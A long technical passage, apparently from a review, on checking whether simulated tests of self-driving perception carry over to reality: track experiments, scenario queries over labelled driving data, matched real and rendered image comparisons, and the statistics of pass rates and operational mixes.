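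These percentages are very uncertain. One of the five unsafe runs missed the 2.5-metre limit by only 6 centimetres, and without it the first figure would be 50%. The 8 runs are also repeats of just two cases. The two cases that failed in simulation had the highest shares of unsafe track runs, which would happen by chance about once in 21 tries, because there are 21 ways to pick two cases out of seven. This is fairly good evidence that the simulation predicted something, but there is too little data to estimate how often its predictions hold.

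The 93.3% also doesn't mean that the simulation catches most real failures. Out of 1,000 random cases, about 20 would fail in simulation and 980 would pass. If the track rates applied to all of them, about 12 of the 20 and 65 of the 980 would be unsafe on the track. The 65 is probably too high, since it rests on a single unsafe run and the researchers chose most of the passing cases they ran on the track for being close to failures. But even if only 1.3% of the passing cases were unsafe on the track, they would account for about half of all the real failures.

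Lambertenghi and colleagues call for benchmarks that report all four combinations of passing and failing in simulation and reality, with separate results for cases near the limit. Comparing totals can hide disagreements. *Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* (2022), for example, requires at least as many collisions in simulation as on the test track, which is a reasonable check that the simulator is not too lenient overall. But if the same rule counted unsafe runs in the Apollo test, the simulation would pass, with 8 unsafe runs to the track's 6, even though M3 was safe in simulation and came within 1.94 metres of the pedestrian on the track.

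### Why the track and the simulation disagreed

Fremont and colleagues list several possible causes. GPS errors could shift the car's starting position. The dummy's platform could not start by itself after a set delay, so a person triggered it when a countdown ended. The simulated laser scanner produced fewer points than the real one, and Apollo ran on different computers in the car and in the simulation.

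To remove the timing error, the researchers took the pedestrian's actual timing from four track runs and re-simulated each run five times. The paths still differed. The simulated car turned more sharply, possibly because the simulator did not model a slight uphill slope correctly. The worst deviation in place or time between the track runs and their simulations ranged from 5 to 11 metres or seconds.

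The five simulations of the same run also differed from each other, by 1 to 4 metres or seconds on the same measure. LGSVL is deterministic, so the variation came from Apollo or its connection to the simulator. This makes the 62.5% figure harder to interpret. If F1 fails in half of all simulations and the researchers happened to see a failure, then two unsafe runs out of four on the track would match the simulated failure rate perfectly. Simulating each chosen case 20 times before going to the track would show how much of the disagreement is due to chance and how much to the sim-to-real gap.

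The results also provide little evidence about neural networks that process camera images. Apollo detected obstacles with networks that process laser scans, and after replaying the track data, the researchers attributed only one of the six unsafe runs to a detection failure. In that run, which ended in a collision, Apollo failed to detect the pedestrian for at least a second. They attributed four others to planning, with Apollo switching between yielding to the pedestrian and overtaking, and one to Apollo's wrong prediction that the pedestrian would walk around the car. The researchers give causes only for the track runs, so a case that was unsafe both in simulation and on the track may have failed for different reasons.

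Track tests also take a lot of labor. Eight people spent half a day setting up and another half day on about 25 runs, or roughly two and a half person-hours per run.

### Rebuilding still scenes

A network that processes single images is easier to test this way because nothing has to move. Sorokin and Friedl rebuilt their 53 car interiors in at most six hours, or about seven minutes per scene.

The choice of scenes determines what the test can show. *3DB* (2021), which describes a tool for debugging image classifiers with rendered scenes, has a useful design. For each of several objects, the researchers physically rebuilt five scenes that the model had misclassified in simulation and five that it had classified correctly. For 85% of the scenes, the model was right on both the simulated and real versions or wrong on both.

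Half of the rendered scenes were failures, so this figure gives a lower limit on how many failures carried over to reality, which the 89% agreement in the in-car test does not. In 100 scenes, 50 would be failures, and the rendered and real results would disagree on 15. Even if all 15 disagreements were failures that disappeared in reality, 35 of the 50 failures, or 70%, would remain.

### When a recorded scene matches a program

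Large collections of driving data already contain labelled images of many situations, so a tester may not have to rebuild the simulated scene. In *Querying Labelled Data with Scenario Programs for Sim-to-Real Validation*, Kim, Shenoy and colleagues (2021) use the scenario program as the search query. The search uses only the labels, which list the objects in each scene with their positions and other features, so it works the same way for camera images and laser scans.

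A label matches a program if some set of random choices in the program could have produced the label. The label may contain extra objects, so a program with two cars can match a street with two cars and a cyclist. Each object in the program must correspond to a different object in the label. The comparison uses only features that appear in both the program and the label.

Their example, with one variable renamed here, describes a car 4 to 10 metres ahead of the camera car and outside an intersection:

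```
weather = Uniform('sunny', 'rainy', 'thunder')
time = Range(10, 12)  # between 10 pm and midnight
ego = Car on road
front = Car ahead of ego by Range(4, 10)
require not (front in intersection)
```

Take an invented label from a straight road that runs north. The camera car is at (0, 0) and the other car at (0, 7), both facing north, and the nearest intersection begins 30 metres ahead. For simplicity, distances here are between the cars' centres. The algorithm translates the program into equations and inequalities and passes them to a solver, one feature at a time:

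1. Could the camera car be at (0, 0)? The program allows any point on the road. The algorithm divides the road into triangles, and the solver finds that the point lies in one of them.
2. Could it face north? The program gives it the direction of the road, which is north at that point.
3. Could the other car be at (0, 7)? The solver looks for a distance d between 4 and 10 that puts the car there, and d = 7 works.
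4. Could the other car face north? It could, for the same reason as the camera car.
5. Does the scene meet the `require` condition? The other car is not in an intersection, so the label matches.

After each successful check, the algorithm replaces the feature with its recorded value, which keeps the next problem small. If the other car were 13 metres ahead, no value of d would work, so the label would fail at step 3. If the intersection began 5 metres ahead, the label would fail at step 5.

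Some features have to be checked together. If a program places two cars relative to the same random spot on the kerb, checking each car separately might give a different spot for each. The solver has to find one spot that works for both.

### What a match leaves open

The labels in the study, from the driving collection nuScenes, gave only the position, heading and type of each object. Under this definition, the first two lines of the example therefore have no effect, and a scene from a sunny afternoon can match a program set between 10 pm and midnight. Similarly, a failure rule about a park ranger's SUV at close range would match any close car.

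A match also doesn't show how likely the scene is. `Range(4, 10)` excludes a car at 13 metres, but a normal distribution excludes nothing, since every value has some probability density. A program that puts a car 2 metres to the left with a standard deviation of 10 centimetres would therefore match a car 20 metres to the left. For the same reason, a program that uses `mutate` to generate close variants of one scene is a poor query. Testers can avoid this by replacing normal distributions with ranges before running the query.

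Other programs are too strict. For example, `ahead of ego` puts the second car exactly straight ahead, but a real car is nearly always a few centimetres to one side, and the solver allows only a small numerical tolerance. Kim and colleagues suggest changing the program to allow for noise in the labels, and their test programs let cars deviate by up to 15 degrees from the direction of the road. A wider range finds more images, but they resemble the original failure less, so how much to allow is a judgement.

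### Five searches through 700 images

Kim and colleagues tested the search on 700 nuScenes images from Boston. Three people looked through the same images, and the researchers counted only the images that all three selected.

| Scenario | Found by all three people | Found by the algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian in an intersection, facing the camera car or crossing its path | 42 | 58 |
| Two vehicles in an intersection, crossing the camera car's path | 5 | 7 |
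| Camera car driving against traffic, another vehicle within 10 m | 0 | 2 |
| Two-lane road with two vehicles in each direction | 2 | 2 |
| Car cutting in from the lane on the right | 0 | 0 |

The algorithm found every image that the three people had agreed on, plus 20 more. Twelve of these were correct matches that the people had missed. The other eight, all in the first scenario, were wrong because of faulty labels. In one kind of error, the label put a pedestrian in the intersection when the image showed them on the pavement nearby. Of the 69 matches, 61 (88%) were correct.

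Label errors can also hide matches, for example when a pedestrian in the intersection is labelled as being on the pavement. The study would have revealed such a case only if all three people had selected the image, so the true number of missed matches could be higher than zero.

The search took between 7 and 40 minutes per scenario and more than an hour for all five, while a person needed about an hour for the same job. But a computer can search millions of images without getting tired, provided the images are simple enough. To make the task manageable for people, the researchers had removed all images with more than four objects, which excludes most busy streets. Busy images are harder for the algorithm too, because it may have to try every way of assigning the program's objects to those in the label. For a program with three cars besides the camera car, a label with four other cars allows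 4 × 3 × 2 = 24 assignments, and one with 30 allows 24,360. The algorithm saves some work by skipping assignments that begin with a combination it has already ruled out.

### Searching videos

Still images can't show whether a car is about to change lanes. *Querying Labeled Time Series Data with Scenario Programs* (Kim, Shanker and colleagues, 2025) extended the search to video. The first moment has to match the program as before. After that, the algorithm checks at each step whether the program could have produced each object's recorded behaviour, such as following a lane or turning left. The tester chooses how many consecutive steps the match has to last.

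In one of their examples, a car follows its lane and changes lanes when a stationary car is closer than a random threshold between 1 and 15 metres:

| Distance to the stationary car | Behaviour the program allows | Recorded behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| 20 m | follow the lane | follow the lane |
| 14 m | follow the lane or change lanes | follow the lane |
| 10 m | follow the lane or change lanes | change lanes |
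| 6 m | follow the lane or change lanes | change lanes |
| 1.4 m | follow the lane or change lanes | follow the lane |

The program allows the recorded behaviour at every step, so the video matches. A lane change at 20 metres would have ruled out a match. A video in which the car only follows its lane for all five steps would also match, because the program allows that too, so a tester interested in the lane change has to check that it happens.

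The researchers tested four scenarios on five videos each and compared the algorithm with two vision-language models from 2024. The algorithm was right on 80% of the 20 queries, GPT-4o on 60% and Claude 3.5 on 45%. With so few queries, the 95% margin on each difference is about 28 points, so the lead over GPT-4o could be due to chance. The vision-language models also had a harder task, since they had to work from the video itself and point out the right objects. Both models are now old, so the comparison is weak evidence about current ones.

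The algorithm's errors again came from the labels. nuScenes does not record behaviours, so the researchers inferred them with another network, which sometimes got them wrong. In one video, a car's label switched from a left turn to a right turn while the car was turning left.

A query took 0.06 seconds on average. The time grew roughly in proportion to the length of the video but exponentially with the number of objects. Two objects can be assigned in 2 ways, four in 24, six in 720 and eight in 40,320. With eight objects, the search reached its 10-second limit.

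### The missing experiment

Both studies tested only the search. Neither ran a detector on the matching images or videos to see whether a simulated failure also occurred there, and no published study appears to have done so since. Kim and colleagues call this last step straightforward once the search has found the images. Running the detector is straightforward, but interpreting the result takes more care.

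Suppose that a detector fails on 87% of simulated scenes with a certain kind of close car, and on 30% of matching photographs. The close cars probably make a difference in photographs too if the detector fails on only 5% of other photographs, but not if it also fails on 30% of those. The comparison photographs should be as similar as possible apart from the close cars, and the detector must not have trained on any of them. The gap between the simulated and real failure rates may also come from differences in distance or background, even if the rendering has no effect. Pairs of real and rendered images of the same scene avoid that problem.

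The number of matches also matters, because a detector that fails on half of all real scenes of some kind will still get two random examples right a quarter of the time. Of the five scenarios in the 2021 study, only the one with pedestrians in an intersection had enough matches for a useful estimate.

### Searching larger collections with language models

More data would help, and the newest search tools are easier to use. Davidson, Ramanan and Peri (2025), in *RefAV*, published 10,000 plain-English descriptions of traffic situations to find in 1,000 recordings. Giving the videos directly to a vision-language model worked poorly. Recent systems instead have a language model write a small search program from ready-made functions, such as "changing lanes" or "near an intersection". In *Claude Code-Driving Scenario Mining for the Argoverse 2 Challenge* (2026), a coding agent writes the program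 and improves it using training examples, and a vision-language model then checks the results for false matches.

The results are still far from perfect. *AutoMine Solution for AV2 2026 Scenario Mining Challenge* (Cao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) presents the system that scored best in a 2026 competition to identify when a described situation occurs. Its balanced accuracy, which averages the accuracy on moments with and without the situation, was 77%, where guessing would give 50%. The system can also query a vision-language model about features that ordinary labels lack, including weather, colour and whether one object hides another, so a tester could use it to search for many of the conditions that the nuScenes search cannot check.

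These systems do not guarantee that the search program means the same as the description. Cao and colleagues found that language models sometimes reversed a relation, such as which car is in front, or set limits so strict that nothing matched. They reduced such errors by running each program on real recordings and giving the model a summary of the results.

A more basic problem arises when the labels come from a detector instead of people, as they usually do in very large collections. If the detector misses half-hidden cars, those cars have no labels. A search for half-hidden cars then returns mostly scenes that the detector handled well, so a real failure looks like a false alarm. Labels from people, or from a different kind of sensor such as a laser scanner, reduce this risk.

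### When the search finds nothing

The search for a car cutting in found no matches among the 700 images, and neither did the three people. This does not show that the simulated failure is a false alarm, because none of the real images tested the detector on that situation. It also does not show that the situation is rare on the road. If one image in 1,000 shows a situation, a random set of 700 will contain no example of it about half the time.

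Before drawing any conclusion, the tester should check that the query is not too strict. One way is to loosen the conditions one at a time, for example by allowing distances of 3 to 12 metres instead of 4 to 10, and see when matches appear. If a small change produces dozens of matches, the original range was probably too narrow. If much looser conditions still produce none, the collection probably lacks the situation or the labels needed to recognise it.

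Kim and colleagues point out that an empty result is useful when the collection is the detector's own training set, because it suggests that the detector has never seen the situation. That would be a plausible cause of the failure, so such images are worth collecting. Until someone collects them, the only way to check whether the failure is real is to rebuild the scene.

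## Comparing matched real and rendered images

Rebuilding a simulated scene in the real world takes a lot of work, so it is often easier to make a digital copy of a recorded drive. Each photograph then has a rendered counterpart with the same street, camera position and cars. A tester can run a detector on both images and compare the results car by car.

### A drive through Karlsruhe and its copy

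The best-known pairs come from KITTI, whose photographs were taken from a car driving in and around Karlsruhe, and Virtual KITTI 2, a digital copy of five KITTI videos. The five videos total about 2,100 frames and show two urban roads, a busy intersection, a forest road and a highway. The makers rebuilt each one in the Unity game engine and moved a virtual camera along the real camera's path, frame by frame. Unity can also render the same drives in fog or rain, but those versions have no matching photographs.

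With such pairs, a tester can ask four different questions:

- Do the two images look alike? One common measure is structural similarity (SSIM), which compares brightness, contrast and local patterns and equals 1 for identical images.
- Does the detector score equally well on both sets of images on average?
- Does it make the same errors on the same objects?
- Does it rely on the same parts of the image?

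A yes to one question doesn't imply a yes to the next. In this invented example, a detector has the same recall on a photograph and its copy:

| Car | Photograph | Rendered image |
|---|---|---|
| A, close by | found | found |
| B, half hidden | missed | found |
| C, in shadow | missed | found |
| D, far away | found | missed |
| E, oncoming | found | missed |

Recall is 3/5 on both the real and rendered images, but the detector misses different cars in each. A developer who saw only the rendered result would add distant and oncoming cars to the training set, although the detector's actual problems are occlusion and shadow.

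As in the in-car test, a high rate of agreement doesn't show that errors on rendered images carry over to real ones. If a detector misses 10% of cars in each version and the misses are independent, the results still agree for 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82% of cars.

### Average scores on two data sets

In *The validation of simulation for testing deep learning-based object recognition* (2024), Fokkinga, te Hofsté and colleagues at the Dutch research organisation TNO compared average scores. They ran small and large versions of YOLOv8 on the KITTI pairs and counted cars, trucks and buses. They kept boxes with a confidence of at least 0.1 and required only 25% overlap. The table shows the large version's results, with percentages calculated from the published counts.

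| Scene | AP, photos | AP, rendered | Vehicles missed, photos | Vehicles missed, rendered | False boxes, photos | False boxes, rendered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 01, crowded urban area | 0.75 | 0.63 | 12% | 32% | 54% | 20% |
| 02, urban road and intersection | 0.50 | 0.50 | 33% | 33% | 56% | 36% |
| 06, busy intersection | 0.63 | 0.66 | 21% | 20% | 49% | 26% |
| 18, forest road | 0.86 | 0.88 | 8% | 6% | 41% | 17% |
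| 20, highway | 0.65 | 0.60 | 21% | 33% | 47% | 25% |

(The published counts for the photographs of scenes 02 and 18 don't quite add up, so their percentages could be off by several points.)

The simulation reproduces the broad pattern, with the forest road the easiest scene and scene 02 the hardest in both versions. In scene 02, the average precision and the share of missed vehicles are the same in both. But more than half of the boxes are false in the photographs, compared with about a third in the rendered images.

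An unpaired test of the two average scores found no significant difference in scene 02 (p = 0.48), but a paired test did (p = 0.014). The paired test subtracts the two scores frame by frame. This cancels out whatever makes a frame hard in both versions, so the test can detect smaller differences. The difference is at most about 1 point, which hardly matters in practice. Both tests also treat successive video frames as independent, which they aren't. Both compare average scores, so neither shows whether the detector missed the same cars in both versions.

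Much of the difference between the two versions comes from the labels. People labelled the KITTI photographs and left out many partly hidden cars, while Unity labelled every vehicle in view. Fokkinga and colleagues removed very small boxes to make the two sets more alike, but scene 01 still had 5,327 labelled vehicles in the rendered frames and only 2,898 in the photographs. An unlabelled car that the detector finds in a photograph counts as a false positive, and a rendered car that it overlooks counts as a miss even if a person can hardly see it. The large gap in scene 01 may therefore be due more to labelling than to rendering.

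One photograph of the forest road shows at least five cars, but the matching rendered frame has three. The virtual camera also seems to point slightly too high. A fairer comparison would score only vehicles that are visible and labeled in both images.

Real streets also contain more objects that a detector can mistake for something else. *Fixing the Twin, Not the Detector* (2026) trained detectors on scans from digital copies of real places, then ran them on real scans from roadside laser scanners. In one of its data sets, two thirds of the boxes that detectors confidently labeled as pedestrians were on street clutter that the copy lacked, so a test on the copy alone could not have revealed these false alarms.

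The second TNO data set matches conditions instead of individual images. Fokkinga and colleagues took videos of an intersection in Eindhoven by day and night, with and without rain, and labelled 60 frames for each condition. They then built a digital copy of the intersection, placed vehicles at random on its lanes and rendered 1,000 frames per condition. The large YOLOv8 model had these average precisions:

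| Condition | Real video | Rendered |
|---|---|---|
| Day, dry | 0.79 | 0.73 |
| Day, rain | 0.79 | 0.72 |
| Night, dry | 0.76 | 0.56 |
| Night, rain | 0.61 | 0.59 |

In the real video, darkness alone lowers the score by 3 points, and rain at night lowers it by another 15. In the simulation, darkness lowers it by 17 points, and adding rain does not lower it further. The small model shows the same pattern. A developer who relied on the simulation would collect images of dry nights, although rain causes most of the drop in the real video. The real figures are rough, since each condition has only 60 frames from a single video, but the simulation clearly exaggerates the effect of darkness.

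### Following single objects

In *A performance contextualization approach to validating camera models for robot simulation* (2022), Elmquist, Serban and Negrut looked at individual objects, small red and green cones that mark a path for a model car. They recorded the positions of the car and the cones in a laboratory and recreated the images in a simulator. They trained one detector on photographs and another on rendered images.

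The detector trained on photographs performed almost equally well on similar cones in real and rendered images, while the performance of the one trained on rendered images differed quite a lot between the two. This is encouraging for testers because most detectors they test were trained on photographs. However, cones in a laboratory are a much simpler case than cars in a street.

Comparing each cone only with its own counterpart was unreliable. When Elmquist and colleagues rendered the same scenes with slightly different camera positions, typically about 1 centimetre and 1 degree apart, the IoU of individual cones changed noticeably.

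They therefore grouped cones with similar surroundings and used the Wasserstein distance to compare the distributions of IoU values in the photographs and the rendered images. For two lists of equal length, this distance is the average gap between corresponding values after both lists are sorted. Suppose that two similar cones have IoUs of 0.9 and 0 in the photographs, and 0 and 0.9 in the rendered images. Each cone's IoU differs by 0.9, but the sorted lists are identical, so the distance is 0.

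The grouped comparison is less sensitive to small shifts, but it can't show whether the detector fails on the same cone in both versions. To check this, a tester could render each scene ten times with tiny camera shifts. If the detector misses a car in nine of the ten images and also in the photograph, the failure has probably carried over. If it misses the car in only one, a disagreement between that image and the photograph means little.

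Some errors also matter more than others. In *Instance-Level Safety-Aware Fidelity of Synthetic Data and Its Calibration*, Cheng, Stöckel and Zhao (2024) propose four measures of fidelity for single instances, covering more than visual appearance. They want tests on synthetic images to reveal real safety problems, and a clean result to be good evidence of safe behaviour on real images. When they adjusted their image generator to reduce the gaps between synthetic and real data, safety-critical errors on the two became more strongly correlated. A higher correlation is useful evidence, but many errors can still occur in only the real or only the synthetic version.

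### The parts of the image that decide the output

A network can give the same output for a real image and its rendered copy for different reasons. A steering network might rely on lane markings in the photograph but on a patch of sky in the rendered copy, and give the same steering angle both times. If the markings wear away, the network may fail on the real road but not in the simulation.

Safaei, Khastgir and colleagues (2026) tried to measure such differences in *Mechanism Parity for Simulation-Based Validation of Autonomous-Driving Perception*. They used 96 KITTI photographs and ten image generators trained to imitate the matching Virtual KITTI 2 images. The generators were based on a diffusion model, which produces an image by removing noise step by step. They ran the photographs and the generated images through three networks with fixed weights: one predicts a steering angle, one marks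 the drivable area and one marks lane lines. None of the three detects cars, so the results may not hold for car detectors.

The measure, called decisive-feature fidelity, takes four steps:

1. Record the network's output for an image, such as the steering value.
2. Adjust the pixels until the output shifts by a set amount, while keeping the adjustments as small as possible.
3. Average the size of the adjustments within each cell of a 16-by-16 grid. Cells with large adjustments mark the decisive regions.
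4. Repeat this for the matching image and take the mean squared difference between the two grids.

A distance of zero means that the same regions decide the output in both images. To check the measure, Safaei and colleagues trained one copy of the steering network to use a small patch added to one corner of the image, and another copy to keep using the road. They set the patch so that both copies' outputs matched the original network's equally well. The measure placed the first copy's decisive regions on the patch 3.5 times as strongly as expected by chance, and this copy's distance from the original network was about twice the other copy's. The measure can therefore detect a difference that does not appear in the outputs, at least for steering. A similar check did not work for the other two networks.

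If similar outputs usually had similar causes, the distance would fall as output agreement rose, giving a strongly negative correlation. The results were weak and inconsistent:

| Network | Correlation of output agreement with distance | 95% interval | Correlation between two ways of finding decisive regions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steering | +0.22 | 0.10 to 0.34 | 0.13 |
| Drivable area | −0.14 | −0.26 to −0.01 | 0.87 |
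| Lane lines | −0.09 | −0.19 to 0.02 | 0.11 |

The last column comes from a check on two other scenes, where the researchers also calculated the distance with a different method. The two methods agreed well for the drivable area but hardly at all for steering and lane lines. The distance may be only weakly linked to output agreement for the steering and lane-line networks partly because it doesn't reliably capture what those networks use.

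Visual likeness was no better a guide overall. Likeness here means similarity to the Virtual KITTI 2 image, which the generators learned to imitate, rather than to the photograph. On the two other scenes, the correlation between likeness and the distance was close to zero for steering and lane lines. For the drivable area, it was −0.41, so images that looked more alike tended to have more similar decisive regions.

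Safaei and colleagues also counted cases that ranked high for likeness and output agreement but in which the image regions that most influenced the network's output differed strongly. They found 426 among 2,880, or 14.8%, compared with the 13.5% expected if the rankings were unrelated. Realism is therefore a poor guide to what the network uses, though realistic images are not especially misleading.

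"High agreement" is also relative in this study, because the outputs generally did not match well. Average agreement was 0.32 for steering and 0.12 for lane lines, on a scale with a maximum of 1. The published example of a good match for lane lines scored only 0.20.

Generated images can also look worse but give better network output. One generator produced visually poor images, with an SSIM of 0.25 compared with 0.59 for the basic generator. Yet on its images, the drivable area overlapped with the one marked in the photographs by 58% on average, compared with 38% for the basic generator.

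The researchers trained nine of the ten generators with extra penalties, for instance for changing a network's output or the image regions that most affected it. None of the nine reduced the distance significantly compared with the basic generator. With 96 pairs, the researchers could have missed a small improvement, and the same group found one in an earlier study using a lighter method of adjusting the generator. So far, the measure is more useful for flagging suspicious pairs for a person to inspect than for improving the images.

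*C-DFF* (Safaei, Khastgir and colleagues, 2026) applied the same three networks to 2,126 pairs of KITTI photographs and Virtual KITTI 2 images, and averaged the pixel adjustments for each type of object. Buildings mattered less in the rendered images than in the photographs for marking both the drivable area and lane lines. Cars, poles and walls mattered more for the drivable area, which gives a developer a reason to check how the simulator draws them. Another network assigned the object types, so its mistakes can distort these results.

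### More realistic images, less certain labels

Game engines draw streets from 3D models made by artists, while neural reconstruction starts from a recording. In one version, Gaussian splatting, a program fills a virtual space with many small, soft-edged blobs of colour and adjusts them until the rendered views match the recorded photographs. If each vehicle has its own set of blobs, a tester can move it and render a scene that was not in the recording.

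Theocharous, Caesar and Zhang (2026), in *CriticalScenes*, used this technique to put cars on a collision course in 53 scenes from nuScenes. When a moved car shows a side that the recording barely captured, parts of it may be missing or misshapen. The researchers therefore chose cars the camera recorded from suitable angles and used a diffusion model to repair the rendered images.

The repaired images look much more like photographs, but their labels are less certain. Each label records where the program placed the car, and the diffusion model changes the picture without changing the label. For example, it could blend a blurred, distant car into the road. A detector that then reported no car would be right, but the test would count a miss. *Digital Twin-Driven Real2Sim2Real* (2026), which also uses diffusion to make renderings more realistic, calls this error semantic flipping and notes that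 it is less likely when the method stays close to the rendered picture. Neither study's published results show how often it happens to cars.

Theocharous and colleagues checked their scenes partly by testing whether a detector could still find the moved car, and removed other severe failures by eye. Of 259 candidates, 188 passed all the checks. Filtering with a detector makes sense for their purpose of training planners, the part of a driving system that chooses the car's path. In a detector test, the same filter would be harmful because it would remove well-drawn cars that the detector misses, which are the failures a tester is looking for. Comparing the car's outline before and after the repair would be a better check, since it doesn't depend on the detector.

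The filter also affects the published recall, which was measured on scenes that had passed its checks and is therefore weak evidence that the cars are well rendered. One driving system found 99.5% of the moved cars at 5 to 15 metres, 90.4% at 15 to 25 metres and 71.8% at 25 to 35 metres. The drop with distance could come from the cars' smaller size or from poorer rendering, and separating the two would require testing the system on real cars at the same distances.

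The training results are better evidence that the images are useful. After training on them, one planner's collision rate fell from 52.7% to 28.2% in a simulator that uses a different reconstruction method. A second planner's rate fell only from 66.7% to 65.2%. Neither result shows whether a detector makes the same errors on these images as on photographs.

Paired data for these newer methods is starting to appear. *RenderBench* (2026) has 1,496 pairs of real and rendered frames from 12 reconstructed scenes, for comparing models that make rendered video look real. One of its research questions is whether models with similar overall scores fail in different ways.

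### How often studies connect the steps

Lambertenghi and colleagues surveyed 235 studies and found 132 with a direct or matched comparison between simulation and reality. These cover whole vehicles and other sensors as well as camera images. Far fewer studies trace the consequences of a difference. Only 61 report measures from at least two of four groups (sensor data or perception, driving behaviour, vehicle dynamics and safety outcomes), and only three report all four.

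Even a study that reports several kinds of measure may not show that one difference caused another. Lambertenghi and colleagues point out that better images can leave a car's behaviour unchanged, while a small timing error can change the result of a test in which the car brakes only just in time. They also note that 179 of the 235 studies try to reduce the gap, but that an improvement over an earlier simulator doesn't show that the remaining gap is acceptable. Outsiders can rarely check such claims object by object, because only seven of the studies report releasing a data set.

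## What a pass rate on generated scenes says about reliability

Most of the tests described so far are meant to find failures, but developers eventually want to use a high pass rate on generated scenes as evidence that a detector is reliable enough to use. The pass rate estimates how often the detector would pass on more scenes from the same program, rendered by the same simulator. That estimate applies to the road only if the program's mix of scenes resembles real driving and the detector responds to rendered images much as it does to photographs.

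### No failures in 3,000 scenes

Even as an estimate for the program alone, a pass rate has a margin of error. The usual formula, √(p(1 − p)/n), does not work for a perfect score because it gives a margin of zero, even for ten scenes. If the detector fails on a share θ of the program's scenes, it passes n independent scenes in a row with probability (1 − θ)ⁿ. For θ = 0.1% and n = 3,000, that probability is about 5%, and it is lower for any higher θ. So if the detector passes all 3,000 scenes, its failure rate on scenes from that program, and only that program, is below about 0.1% with 95% confidence.

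If a network passes all n scenes, the 95% upper confidence limit on its failure rate is 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or about 3/n. A clean run on 200 images, the size of several test sets in the SqueezeDet studies, is therefore consistent with a failure rate of up to 1.5%. A single failure in 3,000 scenes raises the limit from 0.10% to 0.16%, and the tester would need about 4,740 scenes in total, with no second failure, to bring it back to 0.10%. Showing a failure rate below one in a million takes 3 million scenes without a failure, or 104 days at three seconds per scene.

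The chance that the failure rate is below the limit depends partly on how plausible such a low rate was before the test, so the 95% is not that chance. Zhao, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues (2025), in *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing*, a paper on whole vehicles, note that Bayesian methods can use this prior knowledge and sometimes give enough confidence from limited data. The result is then reliable only if the prior is well founded.

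The calculation also treats all failures alike. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, give an invented log of 50,000 decisions by a car's safety monitor, with two false alarms and two missed dangers. They show that when a log doesn't record the type of each failure, even an analysis meant to be cautious can be too optimistic. Marking each image as correct or incorrect by its F1 also loses the type of failure.

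### Scenes that are not independent draws

Suppose the 3,000 scenes are 100 scenes with 30 slight variations each. If the detector handles all variations of a scene alike, the test contains only 100 independent results, and the limit rises from 0.1% to 3%. In practice the detector's results will differ a little between variations, so the right limit is between these two figures. If all 3,000 scenes are variations of a single scene, generated with `mutate`, they are independent draws and the 0.1% limit holds, but only for a program that describes little more than that one scene.

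Reusing scenes causes a similar problem. Once a developer has retrained the detector on its failures, a clean run on the same 3,000 scenes is little evidence of reliability, so the developer needs to test it on new ones. Repeated attempts weaken the result even with new scenes every time. If a developer tests 20 versions of a detector on 3,000 new scenes each, and every version has a true failure rate of 0.1%, the chance that at least one gets a clean run is 64%.

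The calculation also fails for scenes chosen by a search, because a search does not follow the program's probabilities. A tester who knows the probabilities the search used can correct for them with importance sampling, as Zhao and colleagues mention. If the program generates rainy nights 3% of the time and the search picks them 50% of the time, each result from a rainy night gets a weight of 0.03/0.50 = 0.06 and every other result gets a weight of 0.97/0.50 = 1.94. No correction is possible for scenes the search never picks. By the end of the cross-entropy search on TaxiNet, three of the ten stretches of runway had practically all the probability, so further runs would have provided almost no evidence about the other seven.

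### The mix of conditions

Now suppose that a detector misses 1% of cars by day and 8% on rainy nights, and that these are the only two conditions. Its overall miss rate depends on how often each occurs:

| Condition | Miss rate | Share in an even mix | Share in a road mix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Day | 1% | 50% | 97% |
| Rainy night | 8% | 50% | 3% |
| Overall miss rate | | 4.5% | 1.21% |

Both totals come from the same weighted sum,

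overall rate = w₁θ₁ + w₂θ₂ + … + wₙθₙ

where θᵢ is the failure rate in condition i and wᵢ is that condition's share of the total. Zhao and colleagues use this sum to calculate the probability that a vehicle fails on a randomly selected scenario from real operation. A tester can therefore generate as many rainy nights as they like, measure the miss rate for each condition separately and apply the real shares afterwards. Sampling directly in road proportions would give only about 90 rainy nights in 3,000 scenes, too few to measure their miss rate well.

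The low total miss rate can hide a serious weakness. Rainy nights make up 3% of the road mix but account for 20% of the missed cars, and anyone driving on a rainy night faces the 8% miss rate. It makes sense to report the separate rates along with the total.

The weights have to come from a source outside the test, such as weather records, traffic counts or recorded drives. In this example they should be shares of cars, since the miss rate is per car and a rainy night has fewer cars per hour than a dry afternoon. If the true share of rainy nights is 6% instead of 3%, the total rises from 1.21% to 1.42%. Zhao and colleagues point out that the real mix is difficult to estimate and changes over time, for example with new roads and roadworks.

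The proportions within each condition matter too, as they did for the failure rules. If the program draws distances uniformly, the 8% may be wrong for the road even if the 3% is right. Fremont and colleagues note that a Scenic program can draw values such as the distance between two cars from distributions learned from data.

### Situations the program cannot express

According to Fremont and colleagues, conditions that are rare in the real world cause no extra difficulty as long as the language can encode them. A situation that the program can't produce, such as an overturned lorry when the simulator has only upright ones, has a weight of zero in the test, however often it occurs on the road. If such situations make up a share u of real scenes, then

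real failure rate = (1 − u) × rate inside the program + u × rate outside it

If u = 0.5% and the detector passes all 3,000 generated scenes, its failure rate inside the program is below 0.1%, but the test does not measure its failure rate outside the program. If it fails on every scene outside the program, the total failure rate can be as high as 0.6%. Generating another million scenes would not reduce the 0.5% that those outside scenes contribute.

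Recorded driving data can help estimate u. A tester can draw random recorded scenes and use the search described earlier to count how many match none of the test programs. If 3,000 scenes each match at least one program, u is below 0.1%, although only for the features that the labels record.

A system's operational design domain (ODD) is the set of conditions in which it is meant to work, which can specify roads, weather and times of day. Testers often report what share of the ODD their scenarios cover. Zhao and colleagues warn that coverage does not translate into an estimate of the remaining risk, and that it depends on how the tester divides continuous quantities into steps. For example, the NIST grid of 972 scenarios covers every combination of its values, but if a detector fails on half of all scenes that fit one combination, a single test of that combination misses the problem half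 the time.

### Why failures and passes count differently

One confirmed miss on a real image refutes the claim that a detector never misses a stop sign within its ODD, and no number of passes can prove that claim. A claimed failure rate, however, can be consistent with some failures. If the claimed rate is 0.1%, we should expect about three failures in 3,000 random scenes, so a single failure is no evidence against it. If the claimed rate is one in a million, the chance of seeing any failure in 3,000 scenes is only 0.3%, so one failure is strong evidence that the claim is wrong.

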